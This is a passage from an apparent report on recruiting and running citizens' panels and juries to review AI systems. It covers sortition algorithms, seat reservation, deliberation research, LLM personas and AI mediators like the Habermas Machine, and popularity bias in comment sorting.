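LEXIMIN can make this worse. It raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, so in some pools a volunteer can guarantee themselves a seat by falsely claiming a rare combination of traits. Minimising the highest chance protects strongly against this tactic, but often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection.

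Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed a compromise called Goldilocks. In its main version it minimises this sum:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

Suppose the average chance is 10%. A lottery with chances ranging from 5% to 40% scores 4 + 2 = 6, and one with chances ranging from 4% to 30% scores 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. Goldilocks selects the second because its score is lower, whereas LEXIMIN selects the first because its lowest chance is higher. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks came close to the best achievable result for both the highest and lowest chances.

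The organiser can also make the draw public by publishing an anonymised list of, say, 1,000 valid panels and picking one with a lottery machine. A volunteer who appears on 50 of them can see that their chance of being chosen is 5%. The public can check that the draw was random, but not that volunteers described themselves truthfully.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) presents the newest of these algorithms, MaxEntropy, which gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. The result is the same as drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, but MaxEntropy is much faster. Under certain assumptions, it also limits the gains from misreporting as well as any algorithm can. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed on some with unusually many quotas.

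De Azevedo and Gölz also tested how well panels represent traits that have no quota. They removed one quota at a time, such as the one for age, and checked how often the panels still met it by chance. MaxEntropy did better than the standard versions of LEXIMIN and Goldilocks, which draw from a small set of panels and sometimes had no chance of meeting the missing quota. But MaxEntropy gave volunteers less equal chances of being selected. Across 47 of the problems, the volunteer least likely to be selected had an average chance of 3.4% under MaxEntropy and 8% under LEXIMIN.

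For most reviews, recruiting a large and varied pool probably matters more than choosing between these programs, because it reduces both unequal chances of selection and the reward for lying. Organisers can also verify some claims, for example by asking someone who requests a seat as a speaker of group B's dialect to explain a few phrases in it.

### A jury of 12

The makeup of a small panel also depends on chance. Suppose the platform in the invented example draws 12 users at random and all agree to serve. Each seat has an 80% chance of going to group A, so the chance that the jury has no members from group B is 0.8^12, or about 7%. Another 21% of juries would have just one.

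Each juror has a 44% chance of thinking the removal was wrong. About 24% of such juries would start with at least seven members who think so, even though most users disagree, and about 21% would start tied. If the platform drew two juries for the same post, they would start with opposite majorities roughly a quarter of the time.

Reserving seats for group B changes these figures. The table assumes that jurors from each group hold the same views as the group's other members. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

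| Jury | No member of group B | Starts with 7 or more who think the removal was wrong | Starts tied | Starts with 7 or more who support the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 drawn at random | 7% | 24% | 21% | 56% |
| 10 from A, 2 from B | 0% | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| 9 from A, 3 from B | 0% | 27% | 23% | 49% |
| 6 from A, 6 from B | 0% | 61% | 22% | 18% |

Reserving two of the 12 seats for group B, which uses the dialect, guarantees that the jury includes some of its members. But it makes an initial majority for restoring the post less likely than a purely random draw does. Two seats is slightly less than group B's share of users, and the reservation rules out draws in which four or five members of group B are chosen. Reserving three seats raises the chance only a little above the random figure. With two or three reserved seats, the jury can hear from group B, but the group will still usually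 be outvoted unless its members persuade others.

### Extra seats for the affected group

The six-seat jury in the last row is an example of deliberate oversampling, in which the organiser gives the affected group more places than its share of the population. The organiser might recruit members of that group by sending them more invitations, working through community organisations, or offering translation and higher pay. If 6% of people invited from group A accept but only 2% from group B do, the organiser needs 500 invitations to get 30 volunteers from A and 1,500 to get 30 from B.

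Besides citing the group's knowledge and higher stakes, defenders of oversampling can point out that a lone member has to speak for the whole group. In the invented example, one in five members of group B supports the removal, and a jury with one seat for the group would probably never hear that disagreement.

Oversampling can still miss people within the group, especially if the organiser recruits through associations whose members are unusually active or agree with one another. The six-seat jury would probably favour restoring the post, but because of the oversampling, its vote would not be an estimate of what all users think unless the organiser weighted the answers. The organiser should state how many seats were reserved and publish each group's votes separately.

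Some groups are too small to be entitled to a seat on every panel. A group with 5% of users is entitled to 0.6 of a seat on a jury of 12, but to three seats across five juries. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies how permanent assemblies can represent such groups over time while still giving larger groups their share of each panel. This approach suits a platform that holds juries every month, but it doesn't help a group whose only important case comes up in a month when it has no seat.

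### How the public reacts to a panel's make-up

An unbalanced panel may also lose the trust of people who were not on it. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) tested this with 1,308 residents of Ireland. Participants gave their opinion on a universal basic income, then read about a fictional process for deciding whether to introduce one.

One group read that parliament had decided alone. A second read that parliament had first consulted a randomly selected panel that closely mirrored the population. The other four groups read about a biased panel, which overrepresented either university graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent about the policy, by either 5 or 20 percentage points. In every version, the decision and any panel's recommendation went against the respondent's wishes. Germann designed it this way because people tend to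 accept any process that gives them what they want.

Consulting a representative panel raised ratings of the procedure's fairness by 0.17 on Germann's scale, about 60% of a standard deviation, compared with parliament deciding alone. The gain was 0.09 when the panel had 5 points too many graduates and 0.08 when it had 5 points too many opponents. With 20 points too many graduates, the gain was 0.07, not clearly different from the gain with the smaller surplus. With 20 points too many opponents, the gain disappeared. Respondents with degrees disliked a surplus of graduates as much as everyone else did.

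On a jury of 12, each member makes up more than 8 percentage points of the panel, so even a careful organiser will often miss the population figure by more than the smaller bias Germann reports.

Researchers in Luxembourg ran a similar experiment during the 2022 climate assembly, using true facts about a real panel. They split 2,250 residents into seven groups, gave six of them one fact each about the members, and asked everyone how likely they would be to accept such an assembly's recommendations. One group, for example, learned that the assembly had too few people with less education. None of the facts made a statistically significant difference across the full sample.

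Some people did react when the information contradicted what they already believed. Among those who had been sceptical or undecided about citizens' assemblies, learning that the nationality mix matched the population raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4 out of 10. Enthusiasts became less accepting when they learned that less educated people were under-represented, or that supporters of the government or of strong climate policy were over-represented. This evidence is weaker than Germann's because the researchers compared many small subgroups, and some differences could have arisen by chance.

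The two experiments are compatible. Germann's respondents had just lost a decision and read about a bias in the panel that recommended it, whereas the Luxembourg respondents did not yet know what the assembly would recommend. An unbalanced panel may therefore attract little criticism until it reaches an unpopular verdict and the losing side examines its membership. Organisers can prepare by publishing the panel's profile in advance, including members' initial opinions. Germann recommends making policy views one of the selection criteria.

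### How AI companies have recruited the public

AI companies seeking public input have mostly recruited hundreds or low thousands of people. In 2023, Anthropic and its partner produced a public constitution through a project called Collective Constitutional AI. They sought a sample of American adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and region, and screened for people with some familiarity with generative AI. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people in several countries to compare model responses, then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Of the three exercises in the table, only Meta's Community Forums involved discussion. The figures for those forums come from Tech Policy Press.

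| Exercise | People | Countries | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 | 1 (United States) | People in other countries, and people unfamiliar with generative AI |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Just over 1,000 | 19 | People in other countries, and people who could not do the task in English |
| Meta's Community Forums | About 1,500 | 6 | People in other countries, and people unable to join a live discussion |

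Including more countries does not necessarily improve representation. A thousand people spread evenly over 19 countries is about 53 per country, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of around 13 percentage points. Anthropic's sample of Americans would have had a margin of about 3 points if it had been truly random, but a minority making up 2% of the population would have had only about 20 members in the sample.

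Screening reviewers for familiarity with AI is reasonable when they are writing rules for a chatbot, since people who have never seen one may struggle to contribute. It would be a serious mistake when reviewing a system like Amsterdam's Smart Check, because an algorithm's decision can harm a welfare applicant who has never used a chatbot.

In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a joint forum on AI agents with several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Sharing a forum makes it harder for one company to choose a question or sample that favors it. It does not by itself bring in non-users affected by the companies' products.

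### AI personas as stand-ins for missing people

An organiser who cannot recruit enough members of group B could instruct a language model to answer as a member of that group would. This costs almost nothing and avoids dropouts. Some researchers on deliberation propose using simulated discussions to train facilitators or prepare for a real panel, but argue against replacing people with them.

Early results were encouraging. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in American surveys and found that its answers reproduced many of the differences between groups, including differences in how they voted. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) built personas from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The personas matched their subjects' survey answers 85% as well as the subjects matched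 their own answers two weeks later. But the researchers first had to find and interview each person, and an organiser that can do that for group B can invite the same people to join the panel.

Personas built from a short description are less reliable. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT imitate respondents to a large American election survey. The average answers were close to the real ones, but individual answers varied too little, and the results changed with the wording of the prompt and the month it was run. In the invented example, if a model always gave group B's most common answer, its answers would show 100% of the group opposing the removal instead of 80%, and the views of the other 20% would be lost.

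Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined members would say than to what members actually said. Giving group B's seat to a model that answers this way would defeat the purpose of the seat, since many jurors can already guess what group B thinks.

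These experiments all used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may imitate people better. The organiser would still need answers from real members of group B to check whether a persona was accurate. Personas can help the organiser find confusing questions before a panel meets. But if nobody from group B has agreed to serve, the organiser should report the empty seats instead of filling them with simulated members.

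## Running the discussion

A panel can include members of group B and still reach a verdict without using what they know. They may say little, or give way once they see which side most others favour. The convener, who runs the meeting, can influence both by setting the order in which members write, speak and vote.

Most of the evidence comes from court juries and laboratory groups, and it has gaps. *A Deliberative Democrat in the Jury Room* notes that jurors deliberate in private, so research on how they talk relies mainly on mock juries, interviews after the verdict and jurors' own published accounts.

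It is well established that the side that starts with a majority usually wins. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 American criminal juries for *The American Jury* (1966), and the final verdict followed the first majority about nine times in ten. In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies and listed jurors' initial preferences among the factors that consistently affect verdicts. The majority may have been right and persuaded the others with good reasons, so these results do not prove consensus capture. But members also give way for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the case.

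### How part of a group comes to decide for the whole

Some members conform because they do not want to stand out. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic demonstration, in which a student had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The other people in the room were secretly working for Asch, and in rigged rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Students who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but students facing the group followed it in 36.8% of the rigged rounds. Three opponents had nearly as much effect as a larger number. When one other person gave the right answer, the students made a quarter as many mistakes.

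*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%. When the questions were about political opinions, 38% of answers conformed. These results are a reason to give group B at least two seats on a panel, since a lone member would have no ally.

A majority also has more people to think of arguments. Suppose the two groups on the earlier panel, with eight members from group A and two from group B, disagree. Each side has six good arguments, and each member has a 30% chance of thinking of any particular argument for their own side. On average, the eight will think of 5.7 of their arguments and the two will think of 3.1 of theirs. Someone who weighed everything they heard fairly would still lean towards the majority, although the two sides are equally strong.

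Members of like-minded groups may hear almost nothing from the other side. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 people in ten groups, five in liberal Boulder and five in conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and members recorded their views anonymously before and after. On all three subjects, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Average support for the climate treaty fell from about 5.1 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale in Colorado Springs and rose from 9.2 to 9.4 in Boulder.

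Members' views also became more alike within each group. The ballots were anonymous, so fear of embarrassment probably does not explain the whole change, but the experiment did not separate the effect of arguments from other influences. A moderation panel of people who dislike rough language could similarly end up stricter than its average member was at the start.

Groups are especially likely to overlook facts that only one member knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. One candidate clearly had more good qualities than the others. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In others, each member received only some of the best candidate's good points, which made the candidate look mediocre, even though the four members together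 had all the information they needed.

| Information given to members | Individuals who preferred the best candidate before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saw everything | 67% | 83% |
| Good points divided, with most members initially favouring the same weaker candidate | 25% | 24% |
| Good points divided, with members initially split between the weaker candidates | 21% | 12% |

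Discussion helped the fully informed groups but not the groups with divided information, which mostly talked about what everyone already knew. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely than fully informed groups to find the best answer.

Chance explains part of this. If each of ten members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all ten will come up 97% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. Often only one member knows what a dialect phrase means.

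Speaking time is also uneven, and the voting rule affects it. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) formed 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each. The groups discussed how to redistribute income, and their decision affected members' pay. About half decided by majority, and the rest had to agree unanimously. In most mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men.

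The gap disappeared when a few women sat in a group that needed unanimity and when many women sat in a group that decided by majority. A unanimity rule gives the others a reason to listen to a small minority. By the same logic, two members from group B might get a better hearing on a jury that needs unanimity, although the experiment tested gender and not dialect. The convener would have to weigh that benefit against the pressure unanimity puts on holdouts to feign agreement.

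Deference to status can make speaking time even more unequal. *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins, 1957) examined 49 mock-jury deliberations. Jurors with higher-status jobs talked more, and the other jurors chose them as foreperson more often and rated them as more helpful. On a panel reviewing an AI system, members might likewise defer to a software engineer even about the meaning of a slang word that a teenager from group B would know better.

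### Online juries for moderation

In *Digital Juries*, Fan and Zhang (2020) tried running online juries on moderation decisions. They divided the process into five stages: selecting jurors, preparing them, presenting the case, forming a consensus and enforcing the outcome. In one version, jurors voted without seeing one another's votes, and in another, they deliberated. Participants considered juries more procedurally just than platforms' usual moderation, but they disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

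People who only read about juries viewed them less favourably. Pan et al. showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied the description of who had made them. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, but whether they agreed with the decision affected perceived legitimacy more than who had made it. The jury and the expert panel were described as having the same size, a structured video discussion and a unanimous outcome, so these features cannot explain the preference for experts. Fan and Zhang's more favourable result may partly reflect the experience of serving on a jury, which most platform users will never have.

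Meeting by video may make little difference in itself. ABA Journal's *Jurors are as attentive, engaged during online proceedings as those in courtroom* describes a comparison of 54 mock juries, 24 in person and 30 online, that heard the same civil case. Results were nearly identical on most measures, though with so few juries the researchers could have missed moderate differences.

It is harder to test whether the same jury would decide the same way twice, because jurors who remember their first verdict may simply repeat it. To prevent this, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, changed the pseudonyms jurors saw for one another. The researchers could then reconvene a jury on a similar case without its members realising they had worked together before.

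Juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected chance remarks early in a discussion to lead the same jury to different conclusions. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, reports that the experiment involved 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and that groups were consistent about 63% of the time. Combining jurors' views without deliberation made the results less consistent.

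But Hu and colleagues also found that the consistency came partly from polarisation. Juries reached consensus by strengthening whatever opinion most members held at the start. If four of six jurors misread a dialect phrase as an insult, they will probably misread it again in a similar post, and discussion may make both mistakes unanimous.

A little arithmetic shows why consistency is no proof of a sound verdict. Suppose a jury has the same probability, p, of being right each time, and its two verdicts are independent. The chance that they match is:

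p² + (1 − p)²

A jury's verdicts match in about 63% of pairs whether it is right 75% of the time or only 25% of the time. To tell these juries apart, the organiser needs an outside check, such as an explanation of the phrase from several speakers of the dialect.

The same limit applies to tools that use consistency to decide which cases deserve discussion. *Venire* (2024) presents a system for volunteer moderators, who usually enforce their community's rules alone. It predicts which cases they would disagree about and sends those to a panel. On a large set of comments labelled for toxicity, sending a third of cases to panels produced decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. However, if all the moderators make the same mistake, they will not disagree, so the system has no basis for sending the case to a panel.

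### When discussion improves judgment

Discussion can also make a group more accurate than its members were separately. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018), 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then many of them talked in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual first answers.

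The groups did not confer with one another, so a persuasive speaker could mislead only their own group. The questions also had numerical answers, and most people knew something relevant to them. Averaging across groups would help much less with the dialect post if hardly any group included someone who knew the phrase.

*You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a group whose members hold different evidence. Each member knows a random selection of facts and votes for whichever of two options more of those facts support. Members who disagree with the majority then reveal every fact they have for their own option. Everyone takes these facts into account and votes again, and the process repeats until nobody who disagrees with the majority has anything new to reveal.

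Their example has three members and nine facts, five of which support the better option. Each member knows three facts. Two members start out in favour of the better option and one against. The dissenter reveals two facts, which leave both of the others with more evidence for the worse option, so they switch. Without anyone lying or giving in to pressure, the group becomes unanimous and stops talking while some of the evidence for the better option is still private.

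For large groups, the outcome depends on how much each member knows beforehand. Suppose there are 100 facts, 60 for the better option and 40 for the worse one. If members each start with fewer than 40 facts, the group begins with a correct majority but almost certainly ends up unanimously wrong. If they start with between about 40 and 65, the minority's facts first turn the group the wrong way, but some members hold out and their evidence turns it back. With around 70 or more, the majority stays correct throughout. (The results cover odd numbers of facts, which rule out ties.)

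In simulations, poorly prepared groups did better when the facts supporting the better option were somewhat less widely known. Its supporters then began as a minority, which in the model gave them a reason to speak. In the other cases, the problem was that the majority kept quiet while it was winning. A large group in this model would have reached the right answer if every member had shared all their facts at the start. Bauer and Haret acknowledge that their model leaves out strategic behaviour and people who reject evidence. It also treats every fact as equally important, but it still gives a convener a good reason to ask both sides what they know.

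There is also a theoretical argument for using several small groups. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) represent people and policy options as points on a map, with people closer to the options they like more. They measure a voting method by its worst-case ratio: the total distance from everyone to the winning option, divided by the smallest total for any option. No method that uses only rankings and no chance can guarantee a ratio below 3.

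In one version of Goel and colleagues' model, random groups of three each compare two options and choose the one closer to the three members overall. The option that wins the most of these pairwise contests is selected. This brings the worst case down to 2.78, while the same method with groups of two can do worse than plain voting. The result assumes that members reveal how strongly they feel and that the group takes this into account. They chose small groups partly because research on conformity suggests that larger ones would not behave so well. An organiser with 60 reviewers could follow this reasoning and seat them at 12 tables of five instead of holding one large meeting.

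### What a convener can do, in order

After members have studied the case, but before they hear one another, each privately writes down a verdict, the reasons for it and any relevant facts. In Deutsch and Gerard's (1955) version of Asch's line test, reported in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, people who wrote down their answer before hearing the others went along with the others' wrong answers far less often, even when nobody else would see what they had written.

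How the case is presented can influence these first judgments. *A Jury of One* quotes two jury consultants who believed that most jurors lean towards a verdict by the end of the lawyers' opening statements. This was their professional impression, and the article set out to examine such beliefs with questionnaires. A convener could give half the panel the platform's explanation first and the other half the user's.

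Next, the convener circulates the reasons without names or vote totals. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. They were then less likely to identify the best option when the evidence for it was divided among members. The circulated reasons should include facts against each member's own verdict, because the majority might otherwise leave out useful facts. On a small panel, a reason may reveal its author, so anonymity is only partial.

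Members then speak in turn, for a similar time, before open discussion begins. The evidence for strict turn-taking is indirect. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave a range of tasks to 699 people in small groups, and groups in which a few people dominated the conversation did worse. This was a correlation, so it does not prove that making people take turns would have helped.

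Telling everyone who knows what has more direct support. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) found in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion* that groups discussed more of the information that only one member had when everyone knew who had special knowledge of which candidate. In the dialect case, the convener could say which jurors speak the dialect and ask them to begin. Those jurors should be free to decline, since they may not want to speak for a whole group.

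During open discussion, a facilitator keeps people on the question, invites quiet members to speak and asks for missing evidence. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) gave groups of Finns with similar views on immigration a trained facilitator, discussion rules and briefing material. The groups did not become more extreme, and those opposed to immigration became somewhat more tolerant. The Colorado groups had met without this support. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the contrast was due to the facilitators.

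The last step is a second private vote. Suppose a panel of ten votes six to four in its first private ballot to uphold a removal, and after the discussion all ten raise their hands to uphold it. A second private ballot then gives seven to three. Three members publicly supported a verdict they privately rejected, and the private vote shifted by only one. If the ballots carry code numbers, the organiser can also tell whether one person changed sides or several people switched in both directions.

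This comparison detects false agreement, but it cannot show why people changed their minds. The Colorado groups polarised even in anonymous ballots. Members who changed their minds can give their reasons on the second ballot. A new fact is a more reassuring reason than "everyone else seemed sure".

### The Brussels jury on power cuts

A facilitator also has power over what the group may discuss. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) give an unusually candid account of a citizens' jury in Brussels that their own research project commissioned. The jury considered a hypothetical AI system that would decide which households receive electricity during a brownout, when there is not enough for everyone. The organisers wanted to know what conditions residents would set for building such a system.

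Online and street campaigns produced 100 volunteers, and a lottery with quotas selected 20. The organisers held the eight-hour sessions on weekends and paid people to attend, but attendance fell from 14 at the first session to 12 at the second and nine at the last. The jurors spent about a third of the process learning. They also wrote stories about life with the system and illustrated them with an image generator.

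Early in the planning, the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all, because their project was about AI and they wanted a narrower discussion. One juror wrote in a questionnaire that the process was biased because it allowed "no debate about if AI is necessary". The question was still not neutral, even though the researchers had made themselves less directly involved by hiring an outside organisation to run the sessions.

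The choice of speakers narrowed the discussion further. A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave expert evidence. Members of local energy-sharing schemes could have contributed practical experience, but none spoke, partly for logistical reasons and partly because of the researchers' assumptions about who counted as an expert. Jurors repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, but nobody could answer because no design existed.

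The jury produced seven principles, including that the system must meet everyone's primary needs and must not cut off supply without checking the situation. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list resembled the abstract principles experts usually write, and that aiming for consensus had narrowed the debate. But when one exercise made jurors choose which of two types of household should get power first, they struggled with the trade-offs, and their discussion implied that some of these decisions might be too complex for an AI system.

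An organiser could easily describe the result as "Brussels residents support AI-managed power cuts, subject to seven conditions". That would be consensus capture, even if every juror endorsed every condition, because the facilitators had steered jurors away from the option of rejecting the system. It would also present the views of the nine people in the final session as those of the whole city. A better process would have let the jury discuss the excluded question as soon as a member raised it, and recorded the answer before asking for conditions.

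### AI mediators

Some researchers have used a language model instead of a facilitator to find common ground. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants write to the machine instead of talking to one another, and it drafts a statement for the whole group.

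A round takes about 15 minutes and usually involves five people. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The machine combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the drafts that do best.

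The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves, and each person privately writes a criticism of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the group also ranks. Finally, people choose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. In the three main sets of groups, they preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time.

Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, and participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional mediators. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how well the two kinds included the minority view.

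Members' views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Views did not converge in a separate set of groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions.

To measure how much the machine's statements reflected minority views, the researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first drafts gave their views a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms, so the second round of comments gave dissenters more influence over the text than their numbers alone would have.

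Minorities had less influence on other participants than on the statements. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If everyone had been equally likely to switch sides, minorities would have grown more often than majorities, because the majority has more members who can switch. So the statements leaned slightly towards the minority while the participants moved towards the majority. An organiser would need to report both the final statement and the final votes, because the statement alone doesn't show that movement and the votes alone don't show what the minority added.

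The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, including 200 in an online assembly that matched the population on several traits. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. If all five people in a group misunderstood a dialect phrase, the machine could turn their misunderstanding into a clear, agreeable paragraph. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Newer models write better but may not predict preferences better. The researchers found that their specially trained system outperformed a newer, larger model that had only been given instructions.

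In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, some of the same researchers later warned that the model predicting people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). In the invented example, the classifier misreads group B's dialect. A mediator that did the same could misrepresent the group's objections.

They also doubt that success with five people guarantees success with a thousand. A statement designed to please a very large group might be so bland that it has no content, and it would be hard to check whether it was based on opinions people had expressed. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. People could inspect the result at every stage, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

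In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) raise the broader objection that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions, because people need fair and transparent procedures to settle real conflicts of interest, and because taking part is valuable in itself. They are more favourable to using models to support informal public debate. On this view, a mediator could help a moderation panel understand its disagreement, but the mediator's statement should not replace the members' vote.

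If an organiser uses an AI mediator, participants should be able to correct it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose showing people the rankings the system predicted for them. A member of group B could then correct a wrong prediction before the group chose a statement.

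## Choosing which comments participants see

An AI mediator can use every opinion from a group of five, but an open review may collect more comments than anyone can read. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, looked at 19 public consultations on four online platforms. The median consultation had 628 proposals and the largest had 18,859. Most search engine users never look past the first page of results, and participants probably treat a long list of comments the same way. The sorting rule therefore strongly influences which comments people read and vote on.

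### How early votes attract more votes

Many sites list the comments with the most approvals first. This encourages popularity bias, because early votes move a comment up the list, and its higher position brings it more votes.

Suppose the platform in the invented example asks users to comment on its classifier, and 1,000 people visit the page. All of them read the top comment and 20% approve it, which gives it 200 approvals. Only 50 people scroll down to a comment in which a member of group B explains a dialect phrase, and 60% of them approve it, which gives it 30 approvals. The top comment stays far ahead, although readers of the lower comment were three times as likely to approve it. An organiser can detect this problem by recording views and dividing each comment's approvals by its number of viewers. The comparison is rough because people who scroll that far may not be typical.

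People may also vote differently when they can see how others have voted. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided everyone else among eight separate "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with zero downloads, so if quality alone determined success, each song should have done about equally well in all eight worlds.

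In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the group that saw no counts. A song's success also varied from one world to another. The best songs, as judged by the group without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, participants saw the songs in random order with the download counts beside them. The second time, the most downloaded songs came first, and success became more unequal and less predictable. This suggests sorting by popularity adds to the effect of showing the counts. However, the two runs recruited different audiences (36% of participants were female in the first and 74% in the second), so this comparison is weaker than the one between worlds.

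A single early vote can have a lasting effect. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave some new comments on a news site an artificial up-vote and others an artificial down-vote. According to MIT News, the site was similar to Reddit and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to approve it than a comment the researchers had left alone. Final scores for the up-voted comments were 25% higher on average.

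Down-votes had no such lasting effect because they attracted both more down-votes and corrective up-votes, which cancelled out. An organised bloc might therefore gain more by up-voting its own comments early than by down-voting its opponents'.

The artificial votes could have attracted a different kind of voter instead of changing anyone's opinion. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor explains that the researchers could tell these possibilities apart because they observed the same users many times. They found that the artificial votes led more people to vote, but found little sign that the votes attracted unusually positive people. They also found that users changed how often they voted up.

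Neither experiment involved reviewing an AI system. Choosing a song is a matter of taste, unlike working out what a dialect phrase means. Reviewers might resist the crowd because a wrong verdict could harm someone, or follow it because they don't understand the post. On the news site, positive votes led to more positive votes under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. A discussion of a moderation algorithm could fit under either politics or IT, so it is unclear whether the same effect would occur there.

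These experiments are good evidence that visible totals can change votes, but they don't show how large the effect will be in a particular review. To measure it, the organiser could copy the music experiment by randomly dividing participants into several groups, showing each group only its own votes, and comparing the groups' top comments. If two groups have only one of their top five comments in common, chance probably had a large effect on the order. A simpler precaution is to hide the totals until voting ends.

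### Choosing five statements for 100 people

Even if everyone reads every comment and votes independently, a list of the most approved comments can leave out the views of a large part of the group. Suppose 100 participants have voted on seven statements about the classifier, and the organiser can show five of them to a panel. Sixty people approve statements 1 to 5, which all defend, in slightly different words, the strict removal of abusive posts. Another 25 approve only statement 6, a request that the platform stop using the classifier on group B's dialect. The remaining 15 approve only statement 7, a proposal to let authors explain a post before the platform removes it.

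Ranking by approvals fills all five places with statements 1 to 5, because each has 60 approvals. The other 40 people approve of none of them. The panel reads the same opinion five times and may conclude that everyone agrees.

Drawing five of the seven statements at random works better here. Each statement has a five in seven chance of being selected, and on average only about 11 people are left with nothing they approve of. But random selection gives equal chances to statements rather than to people. If the sixty had posted 50 similar statements instead of five, statement 6 would have had less than a 10% chance of being selected.

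A diversity rule chooses statements that differ from one another. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, measure the distance between two statements as the share of participants who voted differently on them. By this measure, statements 1 to 5 are identical, while statements 1 and 6 are 85% apart. Their rule picks statements so that each one left out is fairly close to at least one on the list.

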